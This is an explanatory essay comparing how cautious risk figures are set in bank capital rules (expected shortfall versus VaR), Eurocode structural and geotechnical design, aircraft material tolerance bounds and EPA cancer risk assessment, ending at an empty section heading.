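The Basel Committee replaced VaR with ES mainly because of the size of losses in the tail, not because of diversification. It first proposed ES in 2012 and chose a level of 97.5% in 2013 to give "a broadly similar level of risk capture" to 99% VaR. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal, with 99% VaR at 2.33 standard deviations and 97.5% ES at 2.34. The ES figure is the height of the standard normal curve at its 97.5% quantile (0.0584) divided by the tail probability (0.025).

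The 99% VaR and 97.5% ES differ more when the tail is heavier. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a common model for markets with frequent extreme days. Scaled to the same standard deviation as the bell curve, it has a 99% VaR of 2.62 and a 97.5% ES of 2.91, which are 13% and 24% higher than the bell curve's. Switching from VaR to ES would therefore change little for a bank whose losses are close to a bell curve, but would raise the figure for a bank with a heavy tail.

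The Committee also expected 97.5% ES to give more stable results and often to be less sensitive to extreme outliers. In 250 days of data, the 97.5% ES averages roughly the six worst days, while the 99% VaR is the third-worst day, so averaging should remove some noise. The claim about outliers is harder to accept as a comparison with VaR, because doubling the worst day's loss increases ES but doesn't change the third-worst day. It makes more sense as a comparison with 99% ES, which would average only the two or three worst days.

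### Calibration to a period of stress

A better measure would not have helped much in 2007 if banks had still calculated it from calm years' data. In 2009 the Basel Committee first responded by adding a charge for "stressed VaR", calculated from a period of financial turmoil, to the ordinary VaR charge. Its *Internal models approach*, the standard in effect since January 2023, replaces both VaR figures with a single ES. Banks must calculate it as if markets were going through the twelve months that would have been worst for their current portfolio, chosen from a history going back at least to 2007.

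Banks can't simply run their full models on 2008, because they have no data that old for some of the prices and rates they now depend on. The standard therefore has them work indirectly:

1. The bank chooses a reduced set of market factors with long histories. On recent data, the ES from this set must average at least 75% of the ES from the full model.
2. It finds the worst twelve months for the portfolio and calculates the ES for that period from the reduced set.
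3. It multiplies the result by the ratio of the full ES to the reduced ES on recent data, or by 1 if the ratio is lower.

Suppose the reduced set gives an ES of 300 in the stress period and 100 today, and the full model gives 120 today. The reduced set's ES today is 83% of the full model's, so the set qualifies, and the ES for capital is 300 × 120/100, or 360.

The result is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases if markets behave as they did in the bank's worst year. The standard gives no probability for such a year, so the result no longer has a plain probability attached. It is partly a scenario, a description of what would follow from stated assumptions. In an ordinary year, losses should reach it much less often than the 97.5% level implies.

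The standard adds other margins. Capital calculations based on VaR had assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days, which proved false in the crisis. Banks must now allow between 10 and 120 days, depending on the market. They also get only half the benefit of diversification across broad types of risk. A bank calculates one ES for everything and separate ones for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads, then takes the midpoint between the overall figure and the sum of the separate ones. If these are 100 and 160, it uses 130. The Committee limited the benefit because correlations are unstable and the benefit can disappear under stress. These margins compound, but the Committee chose them deliberately and published their size.

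### No scoring rule for ES alone

The most serious technical argument against ES concerns how to compare forecasts of it. Suppose the company with the storm damage asks two analysts each year for the 95% quantile of that year's cost, and wants to know whose forecasts are better. It could fine them £19 for every £1,000 by which the cost exceeds their figure, and £1 for every £1,000 by which the cost falls below it. Raising the figure slightly reduces the fine if the cost turns out higher and increases it if the cost turns out lower, but the reduction is nineteen times as large as the increase. These effects balance on average when a lower cost is nineteen times as likely as a higher one, which is the case at the 95% quantile. Analysts who want the smallest average fine will therefore report what they believe the quantile to be.

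Statisticians call a quantity "elicitable" if some scoring rule rewards truthful forecasts of it. Gneiting shows that means and quantiles are elicitable but expected shortfall is not.

The single bond shows why. Suppose there were a fine whose average was always lowest for a report of the true 99% ES. The bond has an ES of 80, and so does an investment that is certain to lose 80, so 80 would be the best report for either. If a coin toss decides which of the two the company holds, the average fine for any report is midway between its averages in the two cases, so 80 would still be the best report. But the true ES is now 88, because the worst 1% of cases consists of 0.4% in which the company loses 100 and 0.6% in which it loses 80. No such fine can exist, because it would have to favour a report of 80 when the true ES is 88.

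*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) explains that, in practice, nobody can tell which of the competing ES forecasts is best by comparing their errors, whatever error formula they use. Two banks could report very different ESs for the same portfolio, and a supervisor could not rank them on those figures alone.

Fissler and Ziegel proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) that, under mild conditions, VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair, even though ES alone is not. This means a fine that depends on both figures can be set so that a forecaster does best by reporting both truthfully. In the coin-toss example, the certain loss has a VaR of 80 and the bond has a VaR of 0, so the same pair of figures is no longer right for both and the contradiction disappears. This is a good reason for anyone who publishes an ES to print the quantile next to it.

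The lack of a scoring rule makes it hard to rank forecasters, but a supervisor can check a single forecaster by comparing the average loss on days when losses exceeded VaR with the reported ES. At 97.5%, a year provides only about six such days, so one enormous loss can dominate the average. ES also depends on the shape of the tail beyond anything the bank has observed. For some very heavy-tailed distributions, the average loss beyond the quantile is infinite, so ES does not exist even though every quantile does.

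Regulators still backtest with the one-day 99% VaR, and the Basel Committee now counts an exceedance if either the actual loss or the loss on unchanged positions exceeds that VaR. But a stressed 97.5% ES over ten days or more determines capital. The backtest can therefore expose a poor model, but it can't show whether the model's average tail loss is right.

### The rules in December 2026

The Basel Committee's standards bind a bank only after its jurisdiction has adopted them. The Committee published its market risk standards, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, in 2016 and issued the final version in 2019. Canada and Japan had adopted them by mid-2024, but the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have taken longer.

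American regulators proposed a version in July 2023 and replaced it with a new proposal in March 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Board to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). The Board will vote on 10 December, according to an official notice cited in an investor newsletter (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026). The proposal would raise the threshold for the market risk rules from $1 billion to $5 billion in trading assets and liabilities.

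The industry still expects the change to be expensive. *US Basel III Endgame* (2026), by the derivatives trade association ISDA, estimates the effect of the March proposal using data from the eight American banks that regulators class as globally systemically important. Capital for market risk would rise by about 89% if banks used only the regulators' standard formula, and by about 30% if they used the mix of models and formula that reflects current approvals. ISDA was lobbying for lower requirements, but the gap between its two estimates shows how much the increase depends on whether banks can use their own models.

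The EU has postponed the rules twice, and they will apply from 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted on 4 June, softens them until the end of 2029, mainly so that European banks don't face stricter rules than American ones. A bank whose capital requirement would rise may apply a multiplier that cancels the increase. Banks may also calculate the model-based figures weekly instead of daily. The European Parliament and the Council had the power to block these measures, but the 2027 start date comes from an earlier regulation.

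The Commission expects the UK to apply the standard formula from 2027 and internal models from 2028. Banks calculate ES themselves only under the internal models approach, so on that timetable British banks will not use it to set capital until 2028. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises them, proposed to adopt Basel's version of ES, and the nine responses it received on the internal models rules were generally supportive.

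The Commission describes worldwide adoption of the new models so far as "very limited". It says this and the delays in major jurisdictions have held back the outside data services that would let banks model more of their risks. Researchers judged how well VaR had worked using years of daily figures from before and during a crisis. No comparable record exists yet for ES as a basis for bank capital.

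## Characteristic values, design values and tolerance bounds in engineering

Supervisors can check a bank's VaR because trading produces a result every day. Structural engineers have far less data on outcomes because few buildings collapse, but they can test many samples of concrete by crushing them. They start with these tests when setting cautious figures, then use a target probability of failure, which nobody can observe directly, to guide how much more caution to add.

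The Eurocodes, ten European standards for the design of load-bearing structures, add caution in two steps. Engineers first take a characteristic value, which is a strength or load at a stated quantile, such as the strength that 95% of samples exceed. They then apply a safety factor to get the more cautious design value. They check that the structure could carry its design loads even if its materials had only their design strengths.

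### One grade of concrete

Builders order concrete by strength class. Class C30/37 has a characteristic strength (the 5% quantile) of 30 megapascals (MPa) when tested in cylinders after 28 days, and 37 MPa when tested in cubes, which give higher readings. BSI's *BS EN 1992-1-1:2004* (2004), the British edition of the concrete standard Eurocode 2, lists the mean and characteristic strengths of each class in the same table. For C30/37 the mean cylinder strength is 38 MPa. If strengths follow a bell curve, the gap of 8 MPa implies a standard deviation of 8/1.645, or about 4.9 MPa.

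To check against collapse, the engineer divides the characteristic strength by a safety factor of 1.5, which gives a design strength of 20 MPa. On the same bell curve, about one cylinder in 9,000 would be weaker than that. Each country may also apply a coefficient between 0.8 and 1.0 to allow for long-term effects and the way the load acts on the concrete. The recommended value is 1.0, but choosing 0.8 would lower the design strength to 16 MPa. For accidents such as explosions, the safety factor is 1.2, which gives 25 MPa, presumably because the accident is already improbable.

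Engineers use the mean when they calculate how far a floor will sag. Too much sag looks bad and can damage partitions or windows, but it seldom endangers anyone. The usual limit is 1/250 of the span, or 30 mm for a beam 7.5 metres long. According to Eurocode 2, the mean tensile strength generally gives "the best estimate of the behaviour". The load used in this check is also a central estimate, which for building floors is usually the value that the actual load exceeds half the time.

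Cautious inputs could make a floor worse. Builders can give a beam a slight upward curve to offset the sag the engineer expects. If cautious inputs have led the engineer to overestimate the sag, the beam will stay bowed upwards.

The table gives three tensile strengths for C30/37 concrete: a mean of 2.9 MPa, a 5% quantile of 2.0 MPa and a 95% quantile of 3.8 MPa. Engineers need the high value where strong concrete causes the problem. For example, if a wall shrinks as it dries but its foundation holds it in place, stronger concrete pulls harder on its surroundings before it cracks. The two quantiles are cautious in opposite directions, and engineers choose between them and the mean according to the check they are making.

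### Snow on a roof

BSI's *Eurocode* (2002), the British edition of EN 1990, sets the characteristic value of wind and snow loads at the level that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. Engineers often call this the fifty-year load. The name is misleading, because a heavier load has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of occurring at least once in fifty years.

Suppose the heaviest snow load of the year on a roof averages 0.40 kilonewtons per square metre (about 40 kilograms), with a standard deviation of 0.23, and follows a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for yearly maximums. The characteristic load is then about 1.0. Multiplying it by 1.5, the usual safety factor for snow, gives a design load of about 1.5.

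| Figure | C30/37 strength (MPa) | Share of cylinders that are weaker | Snow load (kN/m²) | Chance of a heavier load in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38 | 50% | 0.4 | 43% |
| Characteristic value | 30 | 5% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Design value | 20 | about 0.01% | 1.5 | about 0.1% |

The roof fails only if its strength is lower than the load, so an engineer estimating the probability of failure has to consider the distributions of strength and load together.

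### The target behind the factors

EN 1990 expresses safety as a reliability index, β. If R is the load a beam can carry and E is the heaviest load that will act on it, the beam survives when the margin R − E is above zero. β is the mean of that margin divided by its standard deviation.

Suppose R has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, while E, over fifty years, has a mean of 52.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The margin, R − E, has a mean of 47.5. If R and E are independent, its standard deviation is √(10² + 7.5²), or 12.5, so β is 47.5/12.5, or 3.8. If both follow bell curves, the chance that the margin falls below zero is about 7 in 100,000.

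EN 1990 sets a target index of 3.8 over fifty years for parts of ordinary buildings. This is equivalent to 4.7 over a single year, or a chance of collapse of about 1.3 in a million. For less important structures the target is 3.3, or about 5 in 10,000 over fifty years, and engineers can reach it by multiplying the load factors by 0.9. For the most important structures they can multiply them by 1.1. For lasting damage that affects only a building's usefulness or appearance, the target is 1.5, which allows a chance of about 7% over fifty years, more than 900 times the chance for collapse.

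It would be far too cautious to apply this target to strength and load separately, giving each design value a 7 in 100,000 chance of being breached. In the example, each value would be 3.8 standard deviations from its mean, so the mean strength would have to exceed the mean load by 3.8 × (10 + 7.5), or 66.5. The index would then be 5.3 and the chance of failure about 1 in 20 million. This is compounded caution, because a beam is very unlikely to be exceptionally weak and exceptionally loaded at once.

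The standard avoids it with sensitivity factors, which divide the caution between strength and load. In the original example, the beam is most likely to fail with both R and E near 69.6, which is 3.04 standard deviations below the mean strength and 2.28 above the mean load. Dividing these distances by 3.8 gives 0.8 and 0.6, the same as dividing the standard deviations, 10 and 7.5, by 12.5, so the more uncertain quantity needs more of the caution.

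Working out these shares for every beam would be laborious, so EN 1990 permits fixed values of 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for load over a wide range of cases. The design strength is then 0.8 × 3.8, or 3.04, standard deviations below the mean, which is close to the 0.1% quantile. The design load is 2.66 standard deviations above its mean, and the load has a 0.4% chance of exceeding it in fifty years. Together, the factors 0.8 and 0.7 are slightly cautious, because their squares add up to 1.13, whereas the squares of exact sensitivity factors add up to 1.

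A second load needs even less caution. When wind is the main load on a roof, for example, the heaviest snow is unlikely to arrive during the worst storm. The standard therefore multiplies the second load's sensitivity factor by a further 0.4, which gives it a design value with about a 14% chance of being exceeded.

### Deriving a safety factor

The design strength of C30/37 concrete is near the 0.01% quantile of test cylinder strengths. This is lower than the 0.1% target because the target applies to the finished beam or slab, whose strength is also uncertain for other reasons. Concrete in a building differs from concrete in a test cylinder, dimensions vary, and the engineer's formula for strength is inexact.

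The 2023 edition of Eurocode 2 has a formula for calculating how much caution all this requires. Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete*, set it out:

safety factor = e^(0.8 × 3.8 × V) / μ

V is the standard deviation of the resistance divided by its mean. μ is the ratio of the mean resistance to the value the engineer calculates from characteristic and nominal inputs.

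One use is for punching shear, in which a column breaks through the slab it supports. The standard assumes variation of 10% in the test strength of the concrete, 12% in the ratio between strength in the structure and in the test, 5% in the effective depth of the slab, 10.7% in the accuracy of the formula, and 4.6% from everything else. Resistance depends on the cube root of concrete strength, so the first two percentages are divided by three. The square root of the sum of the squares gives a V of 13.7%. With a μ of 1.085, the safety factor is e^0.416/1.085, or 1.40, which is the value in the standard.

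About 61% of the variance in this calculation comes from the formula for resistance and only about 6% from differences between test cylinders. More tests on concrete would therefore barely reduce the factor, but a better formula could reduce it substantially.

Engineers may use lower factors if they have better information or tighter quality control. The Institution of Structural Engineers explains that the standard factors in the 2004 edition correspond to a "normal level of workmanship and inspection". If builders meet tighter tolerances for the size of the concrete section and the position of the steel, the factor for reinforcement can fall from 1.15 to 1.10, which saves steel. The 2023 edition extends such adjustments to more situations. The lower factors give builders a reason to reduce uncertainty, and anyone who reads the calculation can see how much caution the engineer has removed.

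The 2023 edition otherwise changes little in the main example. The factor for concrete is still 1.5 in ordinary conditions, so the design strength of C30/37 is still 20 MPa before other coefficients are applied. The factor for accidents falls from 1.2 to 1.15, and shear in slabs and beams without shear reinforcement now has its own factor, the 1.40 mentioned above.

### Why the probability is only nominal

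EN 1990 describes its failure probabilities as "only notional values", which committees use to set factors and compare structures, so the figure of 7 in 100,000 does not predict how many beams will fail within fifty years. The committees derived most of the original factors from long building experience, not from the target. They kept margins that had worked and used probability theory mainly to develop the system further.

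Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated how close the factors come to the target. They took 810 design cases covering steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations under various loads, designed each to the minimum the rules allow, and calculated its reliability index. They then weighted the cases by how common each type of structure is. The second-generation standards let each country choose one of three rules for combining loads. The weighted average index was 3.74 under the most cautious rule, close to the target, and 3.51 and 3.48 under the other two.

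Individual cases varied much more. Under the most cautious rule the index ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about 8 failures in 1,000 to about 3 in a million, partly because the same factor of 1.5 applies to wind, snow and the weight of people and furniture, though some of these loads are much more uncertain than others. Köhler and colleagues then chose separate factors to bring every case as near as possible to the target: 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for people and furniture. The factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. These changes almost halved the spread of the index.

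The snow example has the same problem. The load has about a 6% chance of exceeding the design value of 1.5 within fifty years, compared with the 0.4% that a sensitivity factor of 0.7 implies. Reducing that chance to 0.4% would require a safety factor of about 2.0, even without allowing for errors in the snow model.

National choices increase the variation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) calculated reliability indices for structural members designed with the factors each country had chosen. The indices ranged from 2.9 for a composite steel and concrete slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. JRC still judged the results generally good, noting that a whole structure is normally more reliable than one of its members.

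Even the term "characteristic value" does not mean the same thing for every material. Köhler and colleagues treat the characteristic strength of concrete and timber as a 5% quantile, but that of structural steel as a nominal value at about the 0.01% quantile. Steel's safety factor is 1.0, so its design strength equals its characteristic strength. The characteristic value already includes the caution for steel, while much of the caution for concrete comes from the safety factor. An engineer who compared steel with concrete by characteristic strength alone would therefore underrate steel.

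Human error is the largest omission from the safety factors. According to EN 1990, the actual frequency of failure depends heavily on it. If an engineer misplaces a decimal point or a builder leaves out half the reinforcement, a factor of 1.5 may not be enough. The standard deals with such mistakes through supervision. Designers may check their own work on minor structures, but a colleague should check the design of ordinary ones, and a separate organisation should check the most important ones.

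The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) takes a similar view of probability in its *Probabilistic Model Code*. It explains that a probability in structural design is not necessarily a "relative frequency that can be observed in reality", as it is with dice. The committee rejects scarce data as a reason to avoid probabilities, because traditional safety factors have to rely on the same data.

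We can't tell from actual collapses whether the calculated indices are right. Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that any of the three load rules has led to more failures in about twenty years of use. But the average indices of 3.74 and 3.48 correspond to roughly 2 and 5 failures a year per million members. Even if those figures were exact, investigators would struggle to detect such a small difference among failures caused by mistakes. The low number of collapses is good evidence that the rules as a whole are safe enough, but it can't confirm the figure of 7 in 100,000.

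### Soil and the "cautious estimate"

A concrete plant follows a recipe and tests what it makes, but foundation engineers must work with the soil already at the site, and their boreholes sample only a tiny part of it. Eurocode 7, the standard for geotechnical design, defines the characteristic value as "a cautious estimate of the value affecting the occurrence of the limit state", where the limit state is the kind of failure under consideration.

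*A procedure for determining the characteristic value of a geotechnical parameter* (Bond, 2011) explains why a 5% quantile is usually wrong for soil. A foundation usually fails along a long surface that passes through both weak and strong ground, so the average strength along that surface matters, whereas a concrete beam breaks at its weakest section. The cautious figure for soil is therefore a low estimate of the mean, which Eurocode 7 suggests choosing with 95% confidence.

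This gives the engineer two difficult decisions to make before doing any arithmetic. One is whether the failure would be large enough to average out weak spots. The other is whether to estimate the variability of the soil from the tests at the site or from experience of similar soils. Länsivaara and colleagues give a formula for each combination. Suppose four tests have a mean strength of 100, and the standard deviation is 30 whichever way the engineer estimates it. The formulas give these characteristic values:

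| Source of the standard deviation | Failure depends on the average strength | Failure depends on one weak spot |
|---|---|---|
| The four tests | 65 | 21 |
| Experience of similar soils | 75 | 45 |

The same test results give values that differ by a factor of more than three. When the standard deviation comes from only four tests, the formula includes an extra margin because those tests may understate how much the soil varies. Many real failures fall between the two columns, since a slip surface may be long enough to average out some weak spots but not all.

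Experiments suggest that experienced engineers do not make these choices consistently by judgement. Bond and a colleague, Harris, gave more than a hundred engineers the same test results from London sites and asked each to draw a line showing how the characteristic value changed with depth. For the London clay, where the results were fairly regular, most engineers agreed on the trend but not on the value. Their lines diverged widely for the Lambeth clay, where the results were more scattered. The differences were large enough to lead to significantly different designs, and Bond concluded that engineers "are not particularly good" at selecting a cautious estimate.

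The engineers had only the data they were given. On a real project they would also know the local geology, so the experiment may exaggerate the differences. But the engineers agreed least when the data were scattered, which is when a cautious figure is most useful.

Bond's remedy is a routine that an engineer can carry out in a spreadsheet. The engineer fits a line through the test results, measures the scatter around it, and lowers the line by an amount that depends on the scatter and the number of tests. In one example, an instrument pushed into dense sand gave 60 readings of resistance above the water table, with a standard deviation of 1.88 MPa around the fitted line. The reduction was 0.216 times the standard deviation, or about 0.4 MPa, which lowered the estimate at a depth of three metres from 16.5 to 16.1 MPa. A 5% quantile for a single point at that depth would be about 13.3 MPa.

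This routine still requires some judgement. Bond first fitted a line to all the readings, saw that it was too high below seven metres, and dropped the readings from below the water table, which was at six metres. In a second example he left out two very high readings. Both choices look sensible, but another engineer might have chosen differently and got a different answer. The two engineers could at least see where their calculations diverged, which they couldn't do if each had drawn a line by eye.

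According to Länsivaara and colleagues, the committee that drew up the current system put so much caution into the characteristic value because the number and quality of soil tests vary greatly from site to site. If the standard had started from the mean, it would have needed a long list of safety factors to suit different amounts of evidence. Instead, the factors stay fixed, and the engineer lowers the characteristic value when the evidence is poor.

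### What changes for soil in the second generation

The new edition of Eurocode 7, from 2024, requires engineers to choose a "representative value" for each soil property. The value is called "characteristic" if it comes from statistical analysis and "nominal" if it is a cautious estimate based on judgement. Franzén and Batali, the chair and vice-chair of the committee responsible for the standard, describe the change in *2nd Generation of Eurocode 7*. The committee added the nominal option because engineers often have too little data for statistics.

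Both routes should account for the same uncertainties and, in theory, give the same answer. If they don't, the engineer should find out why. An engineer who uses both can check one result against the other, but one who relies on judgement alone has nothing to compare it with. With the new names, a reader can at least see whether a statistical calculation supports the number.

The second generation also calls the central estimate the "best-estimate" value, which slides from a JRC (2025) workshop list for "prognosis", alongside the nominal and characteristic values. Engineers need it to compare the ground's movement during construction with a prediction, because normal movement would look better than expected against a cautious prediction. Orr, Sorgatz and colleagues explain how to distinguish these values, with five worked examples, in *Determination of representative values from derived values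 for verification with limit states*.

### Tolerance bounds for aircraft materials

A quantile calculated from a few tests may be too high because the samples happen to be stronger than most of the material. A tolerance bound allows for this by covering a stated share of the population with a stated confidence.

Aircraft designers use two tolerance bounds for the strength of metals and composites. At least 99% of the material should be stronger than the A-basis value, and at least 90% should be stronger than the B-basis value, both with 95% confidence. Designers need to use the A-basis value where the failure of a single part would destroy the structure, but can use the less cautious B-basis value where other parts would take over the load.

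In an A-basis value, the 99% is a share of the material and the 95% is the method's reliability. If many laboratories tested their own random samples and each calculated an A-basis value, at least 95% of them would get a value low enough that at least 99% of the material would equal or exceed it. The rest would get a value that was too high and could not tell from their own tests.

The simplest tolerance bound is the lowest result in a sample. Suppose a laboratory tests n randomly chosen specimens and reports the lowest strength as a bound that at least 99% of the material should exceed. The bound is too high only if every specimen came from the strongest 99%, which has probability 0.99^n. The confidence in the bound is therefore 1 − 0.99^n, or 1 − p^n for a bound meant to cover a share p of the material.

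For 95% confidence, p^n must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(p). For the A-basis this is 298.1, which rounds up to 299 tests.

| Bound | Share covered (p) | Confidence | Tests needed if the weakest result is the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-basis | 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 95/95 | 95% | 95% | 59 |
| B-basis | 90% | 95% | 29 |

The same 59 appears in nuclear safety analysis, where analysts run a computer model of an accident 59 times with randomly varied inputs and use the worst result.

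This method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it usually gives a more cautious value than its name suggests. On average, only 1 in 300 of the population is weaker than the weakest of 299 specimens, because the sample has to be large enough to give 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 100 is weaker.

Few laboratories want to break 299 specimens of an expensive composite. If they can assume that strengths follow a bell curve, they can use a much smaller sample and subtract a multiple of its standard deviation from its mean. The multiple falls as the number of tests rises. For a material with a sample mean of 600 MPa and a standard deviation of 30 MPa, the results are:

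| Number of tests | A-basis (MPa) | B-basis (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 481 | 529 |
| 30 | 508 | 547 |
| 100 | 519 | 554 |
| Unlimited | 530 | 562 |

With 10 tests, the A-basis value is 49 MPa lower than it would be with unlimited tests. A manufacturer can use the table to estimate how much more testing would raise it. Going from 10 tests to 30 raises the value by 27 MPa, but another 70 tests raise it by only 11 MPa.

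For very small samples the method becomes useless. With four tests, a 95/95 bound is 5.1 standard deviations below the mean. For the soil with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, that would be −54, an impossible strength. Länsivaara and colleagues' formula for a weak spot gave 21 from the same four tests because its requirement is weaker. Its result only has to be lower than the next single value 95% of the time, whereas a 95/95 bound has to be lower than 95% of all the soil's values with 95% confidence.

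A tolerance bound also allows only for luck in the choice of specimens. The bell curve may describe the weakest specimens poorly, the same problem that the small trading desk's 99% VaR had. Even the method that needs no curve depends on specimens that represent the material in the aircraft. A laboratory that cuts all 299 specimens from one sheet learns very little about a sheet that the factory makes next year with a different resin.

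## High and central estimates published together

An aircraft designer can allow for a weak sheet of metal with a single tolerance bound, but an assessor estimating the cancer risk from a chemical needs many inputs, such as how much a factory emits, how much of it people breathe in, and how likely a given dose is to cause a tumour. In the 1980s American regulators chose cautious values for many of these inputs, multiplied them together and often reported only the result. Critics objected that nobody could tell how cautious the result was. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told its staff to report both a central figure and a high one.

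### How caution compounds

Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors, each lognormal with the same spread as the storm damage (a log standard deviation of 0.8). The 95% quantile of each factor is about 3.7 times its median, so an assessor who multiplies the three 95% quantiles gets a figure 52 times the median risk. But the three factors are seldom all high at once, so the 95% quantile of the risk itself is only 9.8 times the median. The mean risk is 2.6 times the median.

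Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, so we can measure how cautious the assessor's figure is on a log scale. If each factor's logarithm has standard deviation σ, the sum of the three 95% quantiles is 3 × 1.645σ above the median. The standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ, because high and low values partly cancel. The assessor's figure is therefore 3 × 1.645/√3, or 2.85, standard deviations above the median, which is the 99.8% quantile.

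| Number of factors | Product of their 95% quantiles (multiple of the median) | 95% quantile of the risk (multiple of the median) | Tail level of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 95% |
| 2 | 14 | 6.4 | 99% |
| 3 | 52 | 9.8 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 720 | 19 | 99.99% |

The spread σ cancels out of the calculation, so the last column is the same for any σ, as long as all the factors have the same one. The size of the exaggeration depends on σ. With three factors, the product is 5.3 times the 95% quantile of the risk when σ is 0.8, and 1.5 times when σ is 0.2.

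Structural engineers deal with this by giving each input only a share of the total caution. EPA's cancer assessors had no such rule.

### EPA's upper bounds

In 1986 EPA issued guidelines for estimating a "plausible upper bound" on cancer risk rather than a best estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that the agency's senior officials usually saw only this upper bound. EPA's own Carcinogen Assessment Group admitted that the plausible lower bound was zero in most cases, since a chemical that causes tumours in rats at high doses may cause none in people at low doses.

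The upper bound began with the animal data. If two rats out of fifty develop tumours, the best estimate of the risk at that dose is 4%. If the true risk were 12%, an experiment would produce two or fewer rats with tumours about one time in twenty, so 12% is an upper limit with 95% confidence. EPA applied the same reasoning to the slope of the line relating dose to cancer. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, using the upper limit usually doubled or tripled the estimate, and sometimes raised it far more.

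Other choices raised the figure further. EPA converted animal doses to human ones by surface area instead of body weight, which raised estimates from mice about thirteenfold and from rats about sixfold. It counted benign tumours along with malignant ones, and used results from the most sensitive strain and sex. It also assumed that risk falls only in proportion to dose, while other models often gave risks hundreds or thousands of times lower at the doses people receive. For "maximum individual risk", assessors imagined a person who spent an entire life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

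Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if an assessor doubles the expected value of each of five independent factors, the result is 32 times the expected risk. They also cite a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which analysts tried two plausible values for each of three factors. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, and EPA's standard procedure would have produced a figure at the top of the range.

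They argue that such figures can even make people less safe. Suppose someone must choose between two chemicals. One has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The other has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. A regulator who compares upper bounds would reject the second chemical, although its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first. Risk aversion is no reason to prefer the first, because both chemicals have the same two possible outcomes for the person, getting cancer or not getting it.

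Their main real-world example is EPA's 1985 decision to cut the lead in petrol. Opponents warned that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, a carcinogen. EPA had extrapolated its benzene estimate from workers who breathed more than a thousand times the concentration in ordinary air. Its estimate of deaths from lead covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data were for them. The comparison therefore greatly overstated benzene's risk relative to lead's. Such uneven caution could mislead a regulator, but it did not change this decision. Even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations was under four cancers a year, against possibly 5,000 deaths a year from lead. Further analysis also suggested that removing lead would reduce benzene emissions overall.

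### Finkel's reply

Adam Finkel, a researcher at Resources for the Future in Washington, answered the critics in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), first by correcting their arithmetic. Some had argued that if each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the final estimate has a 0.05⁵ chance, or about 1 in 3 million, of being too low. That is only the chance that all five inputs are too low. One input could be so low that the estimate is too low even though the other four inputs are too high. For five lognormal factors with equal spread, the correct chance is about 1 in 8,500, so the estimate is still very cautious.

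He next argued that an upper bound may be lower than the mean. Suppose assessors know each of three factors only to within a factor of 100 in either direction, with 95% confidence. The 95% quantile of the risk is then about 700 times the median, but the mean is about 2,800 times the median, because a small chance of an enormous risk accounts for most of the average. A regulator who followed Nichols and Zeckhauser's advice to use the expected value would have to adopt a figure about four times the 95% quantile.

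This is a good defence of a correctly calculated 95% quantile, but not of multiplying 95% quantiles together. In the same example, that product is about 86,000 times the median, or 30 times the mean. Finkel argues that multiplying three 90% quantiles would be only barely conservative compared with the mean, and that product is about 7,000 times the median. The example also shows a weakness in the expected-value approach, because when uncertainty is this wide, the mean depends mostly on the extreme upper tail, which assessors know least about.

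Finkel also disputed that every assumption was cautious. Critics called the proportional dose-response line the most cautious plausible model, but it underestimated the potency of vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer. A line through the two highest doses implied a potency nine times lower than a line through the eight lowest, because the enzymes that convert the chemical into its harmful form cannot keep up at high doses. EPA also assumed everyone is equally susceptible to a carcinogen, but Finkel's preliminary work suggested that one person in twenty might be about 25 times more susceptible than average. Caution at one step might therefore make up for something assessors had left out elsewhere.

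In another of his examples, two laboratories ran the same animal experiment and their results differed by a single tumour. The best-fitting estimates of low-dose risk differed by a factor of 174, but the upper bounds differed by only 25%. Nichols and Zeckhauser had conceded that best-fitting estimates can be this unstable, but said that the instability reflects real ignorance, which an upper bound hides. Both sides have a point, which is a reason to publish the two figures together. A reader who saw both would know that the upper bound was fairly stable and that the best estimate was hardly reliable.

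The two figures can also move in opposite directions. In 1987 EPA cut its potency estimate for methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8. It used a new model of how the body processes the chemical, with a best estimate for each of 46 biological quantities. Two government scientists then ran the model with a plausible range for each quantity. The 95% quantile of their results was higher than EPA's original figure and more than ten times the revised one. A single number could not show both that the research had lowered the best estimate and that it had not ruled out a higher risk than before.

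Finkel did accept the critics' complaint that a uniform rule is more cautious in some cases than in others. For example, the assumption that someone lives at the boundary of a waste site is nearly true at some sites and far-fetched at others.

Neither side could settle the matter by counting cancers, because the extra cases would have been too few to detect. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an EPA study which estimated that several dozen airborne toxic substances caused fewer than 2,000 cancers a year, even on the standard cautious assumptions. Americans developed about 850,000 cancers a year at the time.

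### The 1992 memorandum

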